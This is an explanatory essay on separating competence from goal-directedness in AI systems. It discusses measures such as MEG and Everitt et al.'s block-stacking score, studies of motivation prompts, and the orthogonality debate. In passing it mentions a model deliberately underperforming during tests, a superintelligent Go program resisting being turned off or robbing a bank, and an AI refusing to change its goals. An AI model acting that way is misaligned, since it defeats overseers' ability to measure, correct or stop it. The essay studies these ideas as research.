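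Ngo objects that Dennett's intentional stance works only if we already know what goals a system is likely to have. We see the beginner's moves as attempts to win because we know why people play chess. Without that knowledge, we might take her for a strong player losing on purpose to please a child. Choosing the simplest explanation may not settle which she is (*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, 2017). We know much less about which goals to expect from a neural network with a trillion parameters.

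Ngo adds that neither approach allows for systems that try to achieve a goal without taking the best actions. This is a fair criticism of textbook expected-utility theory but a less fair one of Dennett's intentional stance. As Shimi pointed out, someone taking that stance can predict the beginner's mistakes as well as her successes.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, accepts that goals depend partly on the observer. According to Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, Sutton starts from McCarthy's definition of intelligence, which mentions achieving goals, and asks how anyone can tell whether a system has a goal. He answers that a system is goal-seeking if people can understand it more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. For example, someone living in a house does best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the temperature steady, while a technician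 repairing it does better to think about its parts.

On this view, a definition of intelligence that mentions goals also depends partly on the observer. But some descriptions are still better than others. For example, someone who thought the thermostat was trying to freeze the house would predict its behavior badly in winter.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their reasons is that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. The mouse's exact goal is therefore hard to identify, but all three descriptions distinguish it from a mouse that wanders at random.

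### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantified Dennett's idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it acts at random.

Their first example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse observes which side the cheese is on and moves one way or the other. It gets a utility of +1 if it reaches the cheese and -1 if it doesn't. A mouse that wanted the cheese might still make mistakes, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every average utility that a mouse could get. For each one, they predict the most random behaviour that would achieve it, to avoid assuming anything else about the mouse. For a single decision, these predictions have the form:

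$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbf{E}[U \mid d,s]\right)}{\sum_{d'} \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbf{E}[U \mid d',s]\right)}$$

Here $s$ is the position of the cheese, $d$ is the mouse's move and $U$ is the utility. The number $\beta$ says how reliably the mouse picks the better move. At $\beta = 0$ it moves at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the best choice every time. MEG uses whichever $\beta$ predicts the real mouse best and compares that prediction with a random guess among the $n$ available moves:

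$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\, \mathbf{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probabilities is then -0.50, compared with -0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

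MacDermott and colleagues say that their predictions cover "all levels of competence", and a clumsy mouse can indeed score above zero. But competence still affects the score, as the same formula shows for some other mice:

| Mouse | Moves towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Always wants cheese, sees well | 100% | 0.69 |
| Always wants cheese, sees poorly | 80% | 0.19 |
| Always wants cheese, sees very poorly | 60% | 0.02 |
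| Sees well, moves at random 40% of the time out of indifference | 80% | 0.19 |
| Sees well, always avoids cheese | 0% | 0.69 |

The first three mice want the cheese equally but get very different scores. The second and fourth get the same score for different reasons. MacDermott and colleagues found a similar effect in a small simulated world with a cliff, where an agent's score fell towards zero as they made it act at random more often. The last mouse scores as high as the first because MEG, like Alexander and Hutter's absolute value, counts avoiding a goal as much as seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the last mouse's score could be made negative instead.

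"Measuring Goal-Directedness" describes MEG as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing a goal instead of acting at random, and this is the best way to read it. The evidence accumulates over decisions. If the second mouse faced ten separate choices like this one, it would score about 1.9, and an observer could become quite sure that it was after the cheese. The beginner's moves over many games could add up in the same way. But even strong evidence that a system is pursuing a goal doesn't show how hard it is trying.

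The score also depends on where one draws the line between the mouse and its environment. In the table, the mouse responds to the true position of the cheese. One could instead count its poor eyesight as part of the environment, so that the mouse responds to a signal that is right 80% of the time. A mouse that always follows this signal makes the best possible choice given the signal, so its score rises from 0.19 to 0.69 with no change in its behaviour. This is a sensible way to exclude bad eyesight, much as Legg and Hutter exclude weak arms. It doesn't help with the chess beginner, who can see the whole board but can't work out what will happen next.

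Handling weak reasoning as well requires an estimate of what the system can do. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) does this by comparing an agent's performance with what it could achieve if it used its capabilities fully.

### Judging moves by the system's own map

Another approach is to look inside the system and check whether its mistakes make sense given what it believes. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. They asked it to move step by step through a grid of walls and open squares to a goal square. They also trained a small neural network to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, a map of where the model took the walls, the goal and itself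 to be.

On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves on the real grid were correct on its reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of its failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of the matches are probably coincidences, though, because there are only four possible moves and more than one can be correct. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better overall than the reconstructed map, which suggests that the reconstruction missed some of the model's information about the grid.

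Other errors look more like distraction. When the researchers put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. They conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this sometimes interfered with the goal in the prompt. The model's accuracy alone would not show which wrong moves came from distraction and which came from a bad map.

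Looking inside a system to find its goal is also difficult. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 very small networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They argue that networks can implement the same goal in many different ways, so there may be no common sign of it. This was a hard test, because a single classifier had to read the raw weights of many separately trained networks. Arghal and colleagues studied one model and looked for something more specific.

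### Ngo's six traits

Ngo wanted a cognitive definition of agency, based on how a system thinks. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had already defined an optimiser this way, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an explicitly represented objective. Ngo thought this promising but doubted whether anything in a human brain is explicitly represented, and instead listed six traits that a system can have to varying degrees.

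| Trait | What the system does | How a system might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and affects it | It models the world in detail but leaves itself out |
| Planning | Considers many possible courses of action, including long ones | It considers only a restricted type of plan |
| Consequentialism | Chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes | It follows a rule whatever the outcome |
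| Scale | Takes account of effects that are far away or far in the future | It cares only about small, local events |
| Coherence | Works as a unified whole towards the plan it judges best | Its parts want different things |
| Flexibility | Adapts its plan when circumstances change | It keeps repeating the same behaviour |

Ngo thinks a calculator probably has none of these traits. It applies its competence whenever someone presses the keys, so it has motivation in the broad sense, but it has no goals of its own. Ngo distinguishes a system's own goals from its design objectives, which are what people or evolution shaped it to do well. The calculator's design objective is to give correct answers, and it can do that perfectly without having goals of its own.

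A GPS navigator is a little more goal-directed. Ngo calls it consequentialist to a limited extent because it reroutes drivers around traffic. It also compares routes, which is a narrow kind of planning, and finds a new one if the driver misses a turn, which is a narrow kind of flexibility. A simple navigator has little self-awareness, since it may send thousands of drivers down the same side street without predicting the jam they will cause. It can also pursue its goal badly. If its map shows a bridge that has since collapsed, it will choose a useless route by the same method that usually finds a good one.

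Ngo suggests that a question-answering system could lack either planning or consequentialism. For example, it might plan only which part of a problem to solve first, and never consider what people will do with the answer. Such a system could be far more competent than the navigator but less goal-directed. If it had the goal of helping its users understand the world, it might notice that someone had asked the wrong question, which would require more of the six traits.

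### Are the traits abilities?

Ngo introduces the traits as "specific additional abilities" that a goal-directed system applies. This is awkward for the 2020 definition of intelligence, which left motivation for the later chapter, because much of that chapter is about competence. Making and revising a long plan are both cognitive tasks. A system that understands how to do a broad range of cognitive tasks should understand how to do these too, so they ought to count towards its intelligence. Ngo's distinction between intelligence and motivation is then partly a distinction between competence at solving problems and competence at managing the pursuit of a goal.

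The difficulty affects some traits more than others. Self-awareness is mostly knowledge, and planning and flexibility are mostly skills. Consequentialism and scale are closer to motivation, because a person can foresee how a decision will affect people in a hundred years and still give those effects no weight. Coherence can fail in both ways. A committee may act inconsistently because its members can't coordinate or because they want different things.

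Ngo could reply that the traits describe what a system does, not what it can do. The description of planning says that the system "considers" many plans, and Ngo remarks that highly intelligent agents may be able to make sophisticated plans without always using this ability. On this reading, the traits depend partly on motivation but also on ability, since a chess player who looks only one move ahead may be unable to look further or may not bother.

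A commenter on *Focus* called xuan described a way to separate these two explanations in a program. Xuan and colleagues model an agent as a planner with a search heuristic, which steers it towards promising plans, and a budget, which limits how long it searches. The heuristic roughly corresponds to competence and the budget to effort. A good heuristic with a small budget may produce the same move as a poor heuristic with a large one, but an engineer could still change the heuristic or the budget separately.

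A better defence of Ngo is that wanting a goal is distinct from being able to pursue it. A travel agent can plan a trip to Peru without wanting to go there, and a baby wants milk long before it can plan how to get any. Ngo allows for this, writing that an AI might have power as its final goal "even without possessing many of the traits above". Ngo also says that the content of a goal matters separately, since a highly agentic AI might aim to remain subordinate to humans.

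Ngo thinks that an agent's goals are built from the concepts it has, so a system may need some competence to have a particular goal at all. Someone who has never heard of checkmate can't aim for it, though they can want to beat their sister at whatever game she is playing. But a system can have a goal and still be very bad at reaching it.

The first two premises of Ngo's argument about AI are that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, and that those AIs will pursue large-scale goals of their own. If intelligence includes skill at planning and adapting, anyone who accepts the first premise already accepts that the AIs will have much of the ability the second requires. That leaves open whether the AIs would use this ability to pursue such goals.

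## Can competence and goal-directedness be measured separately in language models?

To separate competence from goal-directedness, a tester has to know how well a system would do if it fully used its abilities. This is close to the traditional view that being able to do something means that one would succeed if one tried. Legg and Hutter's formula does not include this potential performance, but *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) estimates it for language models. The researchers separately test each skill that a task requires, then calculate how well a model with those skills could do on the whole task.

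### The formula

Everitt and colleagues score a model's goal-directedness by comparing its performance with two other levels of performance:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbf{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbf{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c \in \Pi_c} \mathbf{E}[R_{\pi_c}] - \mathbf{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

Here $R$ is the return, the total reward on the task. $\pi$ is the model's actual behaviour, and $\pi_0$ is behaviour that chooses actions at random. $\Pi_c$ contains every behaviour possible for a system with the model's level of the relevant capabilities, $c$, so the maximum is the highest expected return such a system could achieve.

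Suppose a model has four blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. Two blocks picked at random have an average total height of 15 cm, while the two tallest average 17 cm. If the model could always find the two tallest by fully using its abilities, but its towers average 16 cm, its score is:

$$\frac{16 - 15}{17 - 15} = 0.5$$

A second model is worse at measuring blocks, and its towers would average 16 cm at best. If they also average 16 cm in practice, it scores 1. The two models perform equally well, but only the second does as well as it can. On this measure, unlike maximum entropy goal-directedness, a short-sighted mouse that wants cheese can score as high as a sharp-eyed one. A negative score means a model does worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the testers have underestimated its capabilities.

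### Four tasks with blocks

The models in the study work in a simulated world of blocks. They write commands to measure a block, pick it up or stack it on another, and the program replies with the result. Each height reading is noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The researchers tell the models this and set no limit on the number of readings. With one reading of each, an 8 cm block will look taller than a 9 cm block about one time in five, but averaging nine readings of each reduces this to less than one time in a hundred.

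| Task | What the model has to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower from blocks of unknown height | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers as equal as possible | Listing possible divisions, calculating their heights, picking the best one |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same, but also build the towers | The same three, plus building a requested pair of towers |
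| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All five |

All of these tasks are small. For example, there are only 15 ways to divide five blocks into two towers. To make building harder, the researchers gave each action in Plan and Execute a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and sometimes added an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia to the program's reply.

For Information Gathering, they first asked each model to estimate the height of a single block, using as many readings as it liked, and recorded its errors. A simulation then took the true heights from a real run, added one of the recorded errors to each, and chose the two blocks that now looked tallest. For example, if the true heights were 9.0, 8.6, 8.4 and 6.0 cm, and the errors made the third block look taller than the second, the simulated tower would be 17.4 cm high instead of 17.6. The average tower height over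 10,000 simulations was the height the model should reach if it fully used its ability to measure. The simulations for the other tasks had more steps. In Cognitive Effort, for instance, the simulated model could choose from only as many divisions as the real one had managed to list.

The study covered eight models available in March and April 2025. Three came from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo), three from Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 1.5) and two from Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku). Each model attempted every task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

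### Too few measurements

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed. Several models got full marks on Cognitive Effort. None did on Information Gathering or the Combined task, though those two models came so close that the shortfall could be chance. They also scored very high on Plan and Execute, even though no model did the task perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower on Plan and Execute because they did no better than the others, even though they were nearly flawless at building towers to specification when that was the whole task.

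The most common failure was taking too few measurements. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when its only job was to estimate a height. Taking fewer readings can be sensible, because a builder needs to know which blocks are tallest but not their exact heights. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured the two most promising blocks four times each and the other two only once, and it built the best possible tower. But most models that took fewer readings built worse towers. In another run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, then added, "However, for now, I'll proceed", and built a poor arrangement.

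The larger tasks also involve longer conversations, which can make language models less accurate. To test whether this explained the gap, Everitt and colleagues gave the three Gemini models the subtasks one after another in a single conversation at least as long as the whole task. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so length doesn't explain most of the gap. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the main exception.

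The models' goal-directedness scores put them in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and this order was only weakly related to how well they performed. The researchers also asked them to build a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed at a certain height. The more goal-directed models generally rebuilt it more, although the Gemini models didn't fit the pattern. These results are decent evidence that the score measures a lasting trait of a model, but all the tests took place in one small environment, and the researchers would like hundreds of tasks across dozens of domains.

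### Asking models to try harder

If a model is holding back, encouragement should improve its performance. Everitt and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Information Gathering task. The model built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it performed well below the level they predicted from its abilities.

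Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in five models of about the same age, using more than 1,300 short tasks. Prompts that called a task futile or meaningless reliably made the answers worse and shorter, while prompts meant to motivate the models had mixed effects. The researchers suggest that some apparent limits on what models can do may be due to a lack of effort.

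They also asked the models to rate their own motivation. Higher ratings went with better performance, but a model's rating of its motivation also partly reflects how able it thinks it is. When the models broke their ratings down, interest, challenge and value formed one group, which Nahum and colleagues call "want", while mastery and lack of fear formed another, which they call "able". The two groups correlated at 0.66.

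Newer models respond more clearly to encouragement. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, on essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. They told the models that each piece was a competition entry, and sometimes added a passage urging them to do well. Other language models judged the results without seeing the prompts. Excluding ties, the judges preferred the urged version 76.8% of the time, and the improvement was statistically significant in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

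Zhou and Ackerman found that models didn't write better contest entries when the prize was an outcome they preferred. They first had each model choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries, to work out which it preferred. They then promised that a sponsor would fund one of these outcomes if the model's entry won. Entries written for a preferred outcome beat those written for a less preferred one 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. So a tester can't assume that a reward a model prefers will bring out its full ability, even if the model's choices are consistent.

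Urging a model to do well doesn't teach it Chinese, so the better translations show that it could already translate better than it did with the ordinary prompt. But encouragement may also change how the model interprets the request. The essays it wrote when urged, for example, were longer and used rarer words. If it had interpreted the original request as asking for something short and plain, it might have been trying hard both times.

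### When a model slacks on the subtasks

The formula works only if the subtasks measure what a model can do. Suppose the model that could build 17 cm towers is just as careless when its only job is to estimate a height. It stops after a reading or two, and the simulation predicts towers of 16 cm. Its real towers also average 16 cm, so the formula counts its lack of motivation as a lack of ability and gives it a score of 1 instead of 0.5.

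This could easily have affected the study. In one height test, Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged three readings of a block and answered 9.26 cm, when the true height was 9.46 cm, though it could have taken thirty readings. The simulation treats such errors as the limit of the model's ability. Everitt and colleagues also use the number of readings in this test as another measure of goal-directedness, because each extra reading is worth less than the last and a more persistent model will take more of them. Stopping early therefore counts as lower ability in the simulation and as lower goal-directedness when readings are counted.

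The researchers acknowledge assuming that short subtasks require less goal-directedness than long ones. They argue that the results support this, since otherwise the models would either have got full marks or have lost accuracy only because of the longer conversations. The results are good evidence that the models make more effort on subtasks than on whole tasks, but they don't show that the models make their best effort on subtasks. Arghal and colleagues also mention the risk that a model might deliberately underperform during tests, which would make its capabilities look lower than they are.

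A tester could reduce the problem by running each subtask with several prompts, including encouraging ones, and using the best result. Bitterman's suggestion to test animals at many levels of hunger follows the same reasoning. Using several prompts would raise the estimate of what a model can do, but another prompt might raise it further.

### Combining skills is also a skill

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model might do its best on every subtask and still fail the whole task if it doesn't know how to combine the skills. Under the formula, this failure would count as a lack of goal-directedness.

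*STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) looked for such failures in six small open models. In one example, a word problem about selling eggs requires addition, subtraction and multiplication. A model fails the problem, even when given the result of the addition, but does the multiplication correctly when also given the result of the subtraction. The researchers call this a gap in combining skills.

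Everitt and colleagues might well describe a similar pattern as low goal-directedness, because the model can do each step separately but doesn't do them all together. Supplying answers makes a problem both simpler and less work, so we can't tell from this test which description is right.

Other experiments point more clearly to a lack of skill. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that showing open models examples of simple tasks could make them worse at a task that combined them, because the models often didn't recognise which skills to use or how to assemble them. It is hard to see why extra examples would make a model less willing to try. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B to convert chess positions from a compact notation into a drawn board, reason about the board,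 and convert it back. The model almost never got the whole sequence exactly right, even though it had practised every part.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. A compound task can present several possible next steps at once, while a task that uses a single skill never does. How well a model performs each skill therefore doesn't limit how often it will choose the wrong next step. In the height test, for example, a model only has to decide whether to take another reading. In the tower task, it also has to decide which block to measure next and when to start building.

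The simulation for Information Gathering leaves this out. It adds measurement errors but then picks the two blocks that look tallest and stacks them perfectly. *GDM paper*, a forum post about the study, makes the related point that the method works only when a task divides cleanly into subtasks from which one can calculate its result.

Everitt and colleagues found that the models' written reasoning nearly always described the right approach to the whole task, although some models needed a reminder that their first arrangement might not be the best. A lack of skill is therefore less likely in their study than in the experiments on small open models. The run in which Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should measure more and then didn't is especially hard to explain as a failure to identify the right step.

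Besides carelessness, training may also explain a low score. Developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. The researchers note that people and animals also weigh a goal against background aims such as saving energy. A low score shows that a model isn't using its full ability on the goal in the prompt, but the model may still be pursuing another goal, such as brevity, very effectively.

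The goal-directedness score will be too high if a model doesn't try its hardest on the subtasks, and too low if it has trouble combining skills. Either could happen, so a score of 0.7 is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the model's goal-directedness.

### Effort, intention and excess

An agent can search more without being more motivated. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied agents that search for information with tools and were told how many actions they had. When researchers doubled that number from 8 to 16, the agents roughly doubled their searches of a source that kept failing. They answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and were no more successful. Counting searches would make the agents look more persistent with 16 actions, but they were mostly using up their budget.

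*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes a model of testing in which a system can have too much of a tendency as well as too little. In standard models, more ability always raises the chance of a correct answer, but in this one each question has a range within which a tendency helps. A question about investing might suit a moderate attitude to risk, so a reckless system and a timid one would both get it wrong. The study found that such tendencies produced predictable differences in performance between systems with similar capabilities. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), provides tests for more tendencies. The four in the original study included risk aversion and giving opinions beyond one's knowledge, but not effort, which would be a natural addition.

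Another way to separate competence from motivation is to score what a system attempts and what it completes. *Just Do It!?* (2025) did this with agents that operate a computer, using tasks in which they should have noticed that pursuing the user's goal was unsafe or made no sense. Qwen2.5-7B showed an intention to continue in 84.4% of cases but completed only 21.1%. GPT-5 showed that intention at least as often and completed at least 45.5%. The smaller model looked safer by completion rate only because it was less able. This method doesn't require estimates from subtasks, but it doesn't measure how hard a system tried.

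### Looking inside the model

Arghal and colleagues also don't use subtasks. Their February 2026 study compares GPT-OSS-20B's moves through a grid with a map reconstructed from the model's internal activity. In the initial behavioural tests, the share of correct moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% on mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just following a habit such as moving right. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

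These results suggest that the model was pursuing the goal but found some grids difficult. The reconstructed maps classified around 70% of squares correctly and, even on the largest grids, placed the goal and the model's own position within two squares of the truth on average. They were much less accurate about walls. On grids with few walls, 88.4% of the model's wrong moves would have been correct if the reconstructed map had been accurate, compared with 37.4% in mazes. A faulty map therefore explains most of its mistakes on the easier grids. In mazes, the model may have planned badly, or the reconstruction may have missed walls that the model represented internally.

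The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its internal activity. The decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activity from before the model wrote out its reasoning, and 66.5% using activity from afterwards. For sequences of five or more moves, it was more accurate with the earlier activity. It got five in a row right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guesses. This is some evidence that the model had a rough plan beyond the next step, and a record of the moves alone wouldn't provide that evidence.

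The researchers could read a map from the model's activity, but that doesn't prove the model uses it. When they replaced parts of this activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place, the model's choice of moves changed only if they did so in all layers at once.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, had more success with the coding model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B. They had it write programs in several steps and studied its attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another. From the output of 122 heads, they could usually describe the next step before the model began to write it. At the indentation before the relevant line of code, the description matched what the model then did more than 90% of the time.

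They then copied this output into a run in another programming language. In up to 96% of cases, the model carried out at least part of the same step in the new language. A signal for checking whether a word is a palindrome, for example, could lead to that check in either Python or C++. The signal therefore specified what to do but not how to do it, which is close to separating goal from skill inside the model. But it doesn't show how much effort the model will make, so it couldn't replace the score from the block tasks.

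### Do the 2025 results still hold?

Nobody appears to have published scores on Everitt and colleagues' measure for the leading models of 2026. The old scores are a poor guide to these models. *GDM paper* notes that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 already scored over 95%, and GPT-4 over 70%, so the block tasks would leave little room for improvement. The study also excluded models that reason at length before answering, which have since become standard, because they often made up the program's replies.

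The general finding has held up better. Zhou and Ackerman's results show that several newer models still don't do their best work unless asked to. Agents also still seem to gather too little information. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 rounds to find out which of two partners was better, but they usually settled on one within the first few, and often chose the worse one. Models differ a good deal, though. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini spent far more of its early steps scanning and measuring than some other models.

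Newer models still do worse on compound tasks than on direct commands, but this alone is weak evidence about motivation. *GroundAct* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 carried out 95.3% of direct commands in a simulated environment and 79.4% of tasks that required compound reasoning. A model that tried equally hard throughout and succeeded at each step 95.3% of the time would complete a five-step task about 79% of the time. A drop is evidence of lower goal-directedness only if it is larger than one would expect from the model's skills.

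Harder tests would give current models more chances to fail, but they also make it harder to find out why a model fails. Arghal and colleagues hid parts of their grids until the model came near them. Even GPT-5.1 retraced its steps unnecessarily and headed for dead ends it had already seen. The researchers went back to fully visible grids because they couldn't tell whether the model was unable to do better or was failing to pursue the goal.

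## Would a highly intelligent AI have goals of its own?

The language models in the block-stacking tests got their goals from a prompt. Two easily confused claims bear on whether a far more capable AI would have goals of its own. The orthogonality thesis is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. The other is that it could have no goals at all. An AI that was brilliant at making paperclips and wanted nothing else would illustrate the orthogonality thesis, but it wouldn't show that intelligence can exist without goals.

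### Almost any goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave the thesis its name, argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. Bostrom imagines an AI that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another that wants to calculate digits of pi forever.

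Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This defines competence, since a retired general can be skilled at planning campaigns without having one to plan. It also makes the thesis fairly easy to accept, because a good method for finding routes works for any destination. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

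Some might object that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is really worth doing, and would then want to do it. This objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. But Bostrom thinks the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. A moral belief might motivate an AI, but less strongly than its desire for paperclips. Or the AI might be superb at planning and never form the moral belief.

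Bostrom also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit calls this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at arranging his life so that all his pain fell on Tuesdays.

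The thesis concerns what is logically possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend this modest claim but then rely on a much stronger one about the AIs people are likely to build. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong deliberately defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially any goals can exist in our universe.

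Bostrom's thesis supports part of what Ngo wanted, because it implies that we can't infer what an agent wants from how competent it is. Legg and Hutter's sentence is compatible with the thesis, since it doesn't specify which goals an agent achieves. Their formula fits less well, because a superb paperclip-maker that ignored reward would get a low score. Bostrom's thesis is about agents that already have final goals, so it leaves open whether an intelligent system needs any.

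### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the case to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

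They say that "intelligence" means general intelligence in the premise about control (the whole range of human mental abilities, raised to a higher level) but instrumental intelligence in the premise about goals (the ability to find good means to a given end). They cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of the instrumental sense. An argument that changes the meaning of a word halfway through is invalid. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a forum essay, makes a similar complaint and counts three conceptions of intelligence in Bostrom's later book.

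Müller and Cannon then try using one sense of intelligence throughout the argument. People sometimes reflect on their goals and change them, so an AI with general intelligence should be able to as well, and it might decide that paperclips aren't worth much. An AI with purely instrumental intelligence might never go beyond its assigned task. AlphaGo, for example, plays Go better than any human but isn't a threat to anyone. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to reason about things beyond the board and realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off.

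Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out an order, and a general, who also has to decide which battles are worth fighting. They then imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. Believers in AI risk expect it to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but not to conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. Müller and Cannon can't see why its thinking would stop there.

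Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent paperclip-maker could ask itself whether to care about ecosystems instead. But it would need a standard for comparing the two goals, and while it was deciding, that standard would still be the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it would keep the goal it had. Häggström describes one exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the paperclip-maker changes its goal, and promises a mountain of paperclips if it does. The paperclip-maker would then agree, because changing its goal would lead to more paperclips.

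Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from accepting it. Greater intelligence makes someone less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. Similarly, if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise is not better than breaking one when both lead to the same number of wins, and an intelligent Go program would reject the claim that it is.

That part of the reply is less convincing, because a program that understood English would know that people don't use "better" to mean "leads to more wins at Go". It could agree that it ought, in the ordinary sense, to keep its promises, and still not care. This seems a simpler answer to Müller and Cannon. Reasoning about ethics is a cognitive task, and a con artist may be very good at it, but acting on the conclusion also takes motivation.

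Müller and Cannon consider this answer and ask whether moral insight is possible without moral motivation. Häggström also leaves some questions about objective moral truth unsettled. Philosophers in Kant's tradition hold that someone who really knows what is right has some motivation to do it. If they are right, competence at ethics cannot be fully separated from motivation, though competence at chemistry still could be.

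With Ngo's definition, "intelligence" can keep the same meaning in both premises. However, a superintelligent AI would then be *able* to escape human control but might not try to. Müller and Cannon also notice this gap. They say such an AI might have no motivation at all, and ask whether it would still be an existential risk.

### Ngo's arguments on both sides

Ngo argued in 2020 that intelligence doesn't automatically bring agency. On this view, agency is a set of abilities, including planning and self-awareness, that an AI will develop only if its training selects for them. Ngo could imagine language models becoming competent enough to answer questions no human could, without ever acquiring those abilities. The human visual system is a smaller example, since it does sophisticated work whenever someone recognises a friend in a crowd but isn't very goal-directed in its own right.

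Ngo also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. It suggests that building a machine that can do scientific research might be easier than building one that has desires, which are more deeply ingrained in people. Understanding the world and changing it may seem inseparable to us only because evolution selected our ancestors for their ability to act.

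But Ngo also gave reasons to expect that a highly intelligent AI would have goals of its own. Humans developed general intelligence because they had to pursue goals in an open-ended environment, and developers might train an AI in a similar way. In a rich simulated world, or in very long conversations, agents that think far ahead will generally earn more reward. Competition with other agents would add pressure to consider more plans and adapt them quickly.

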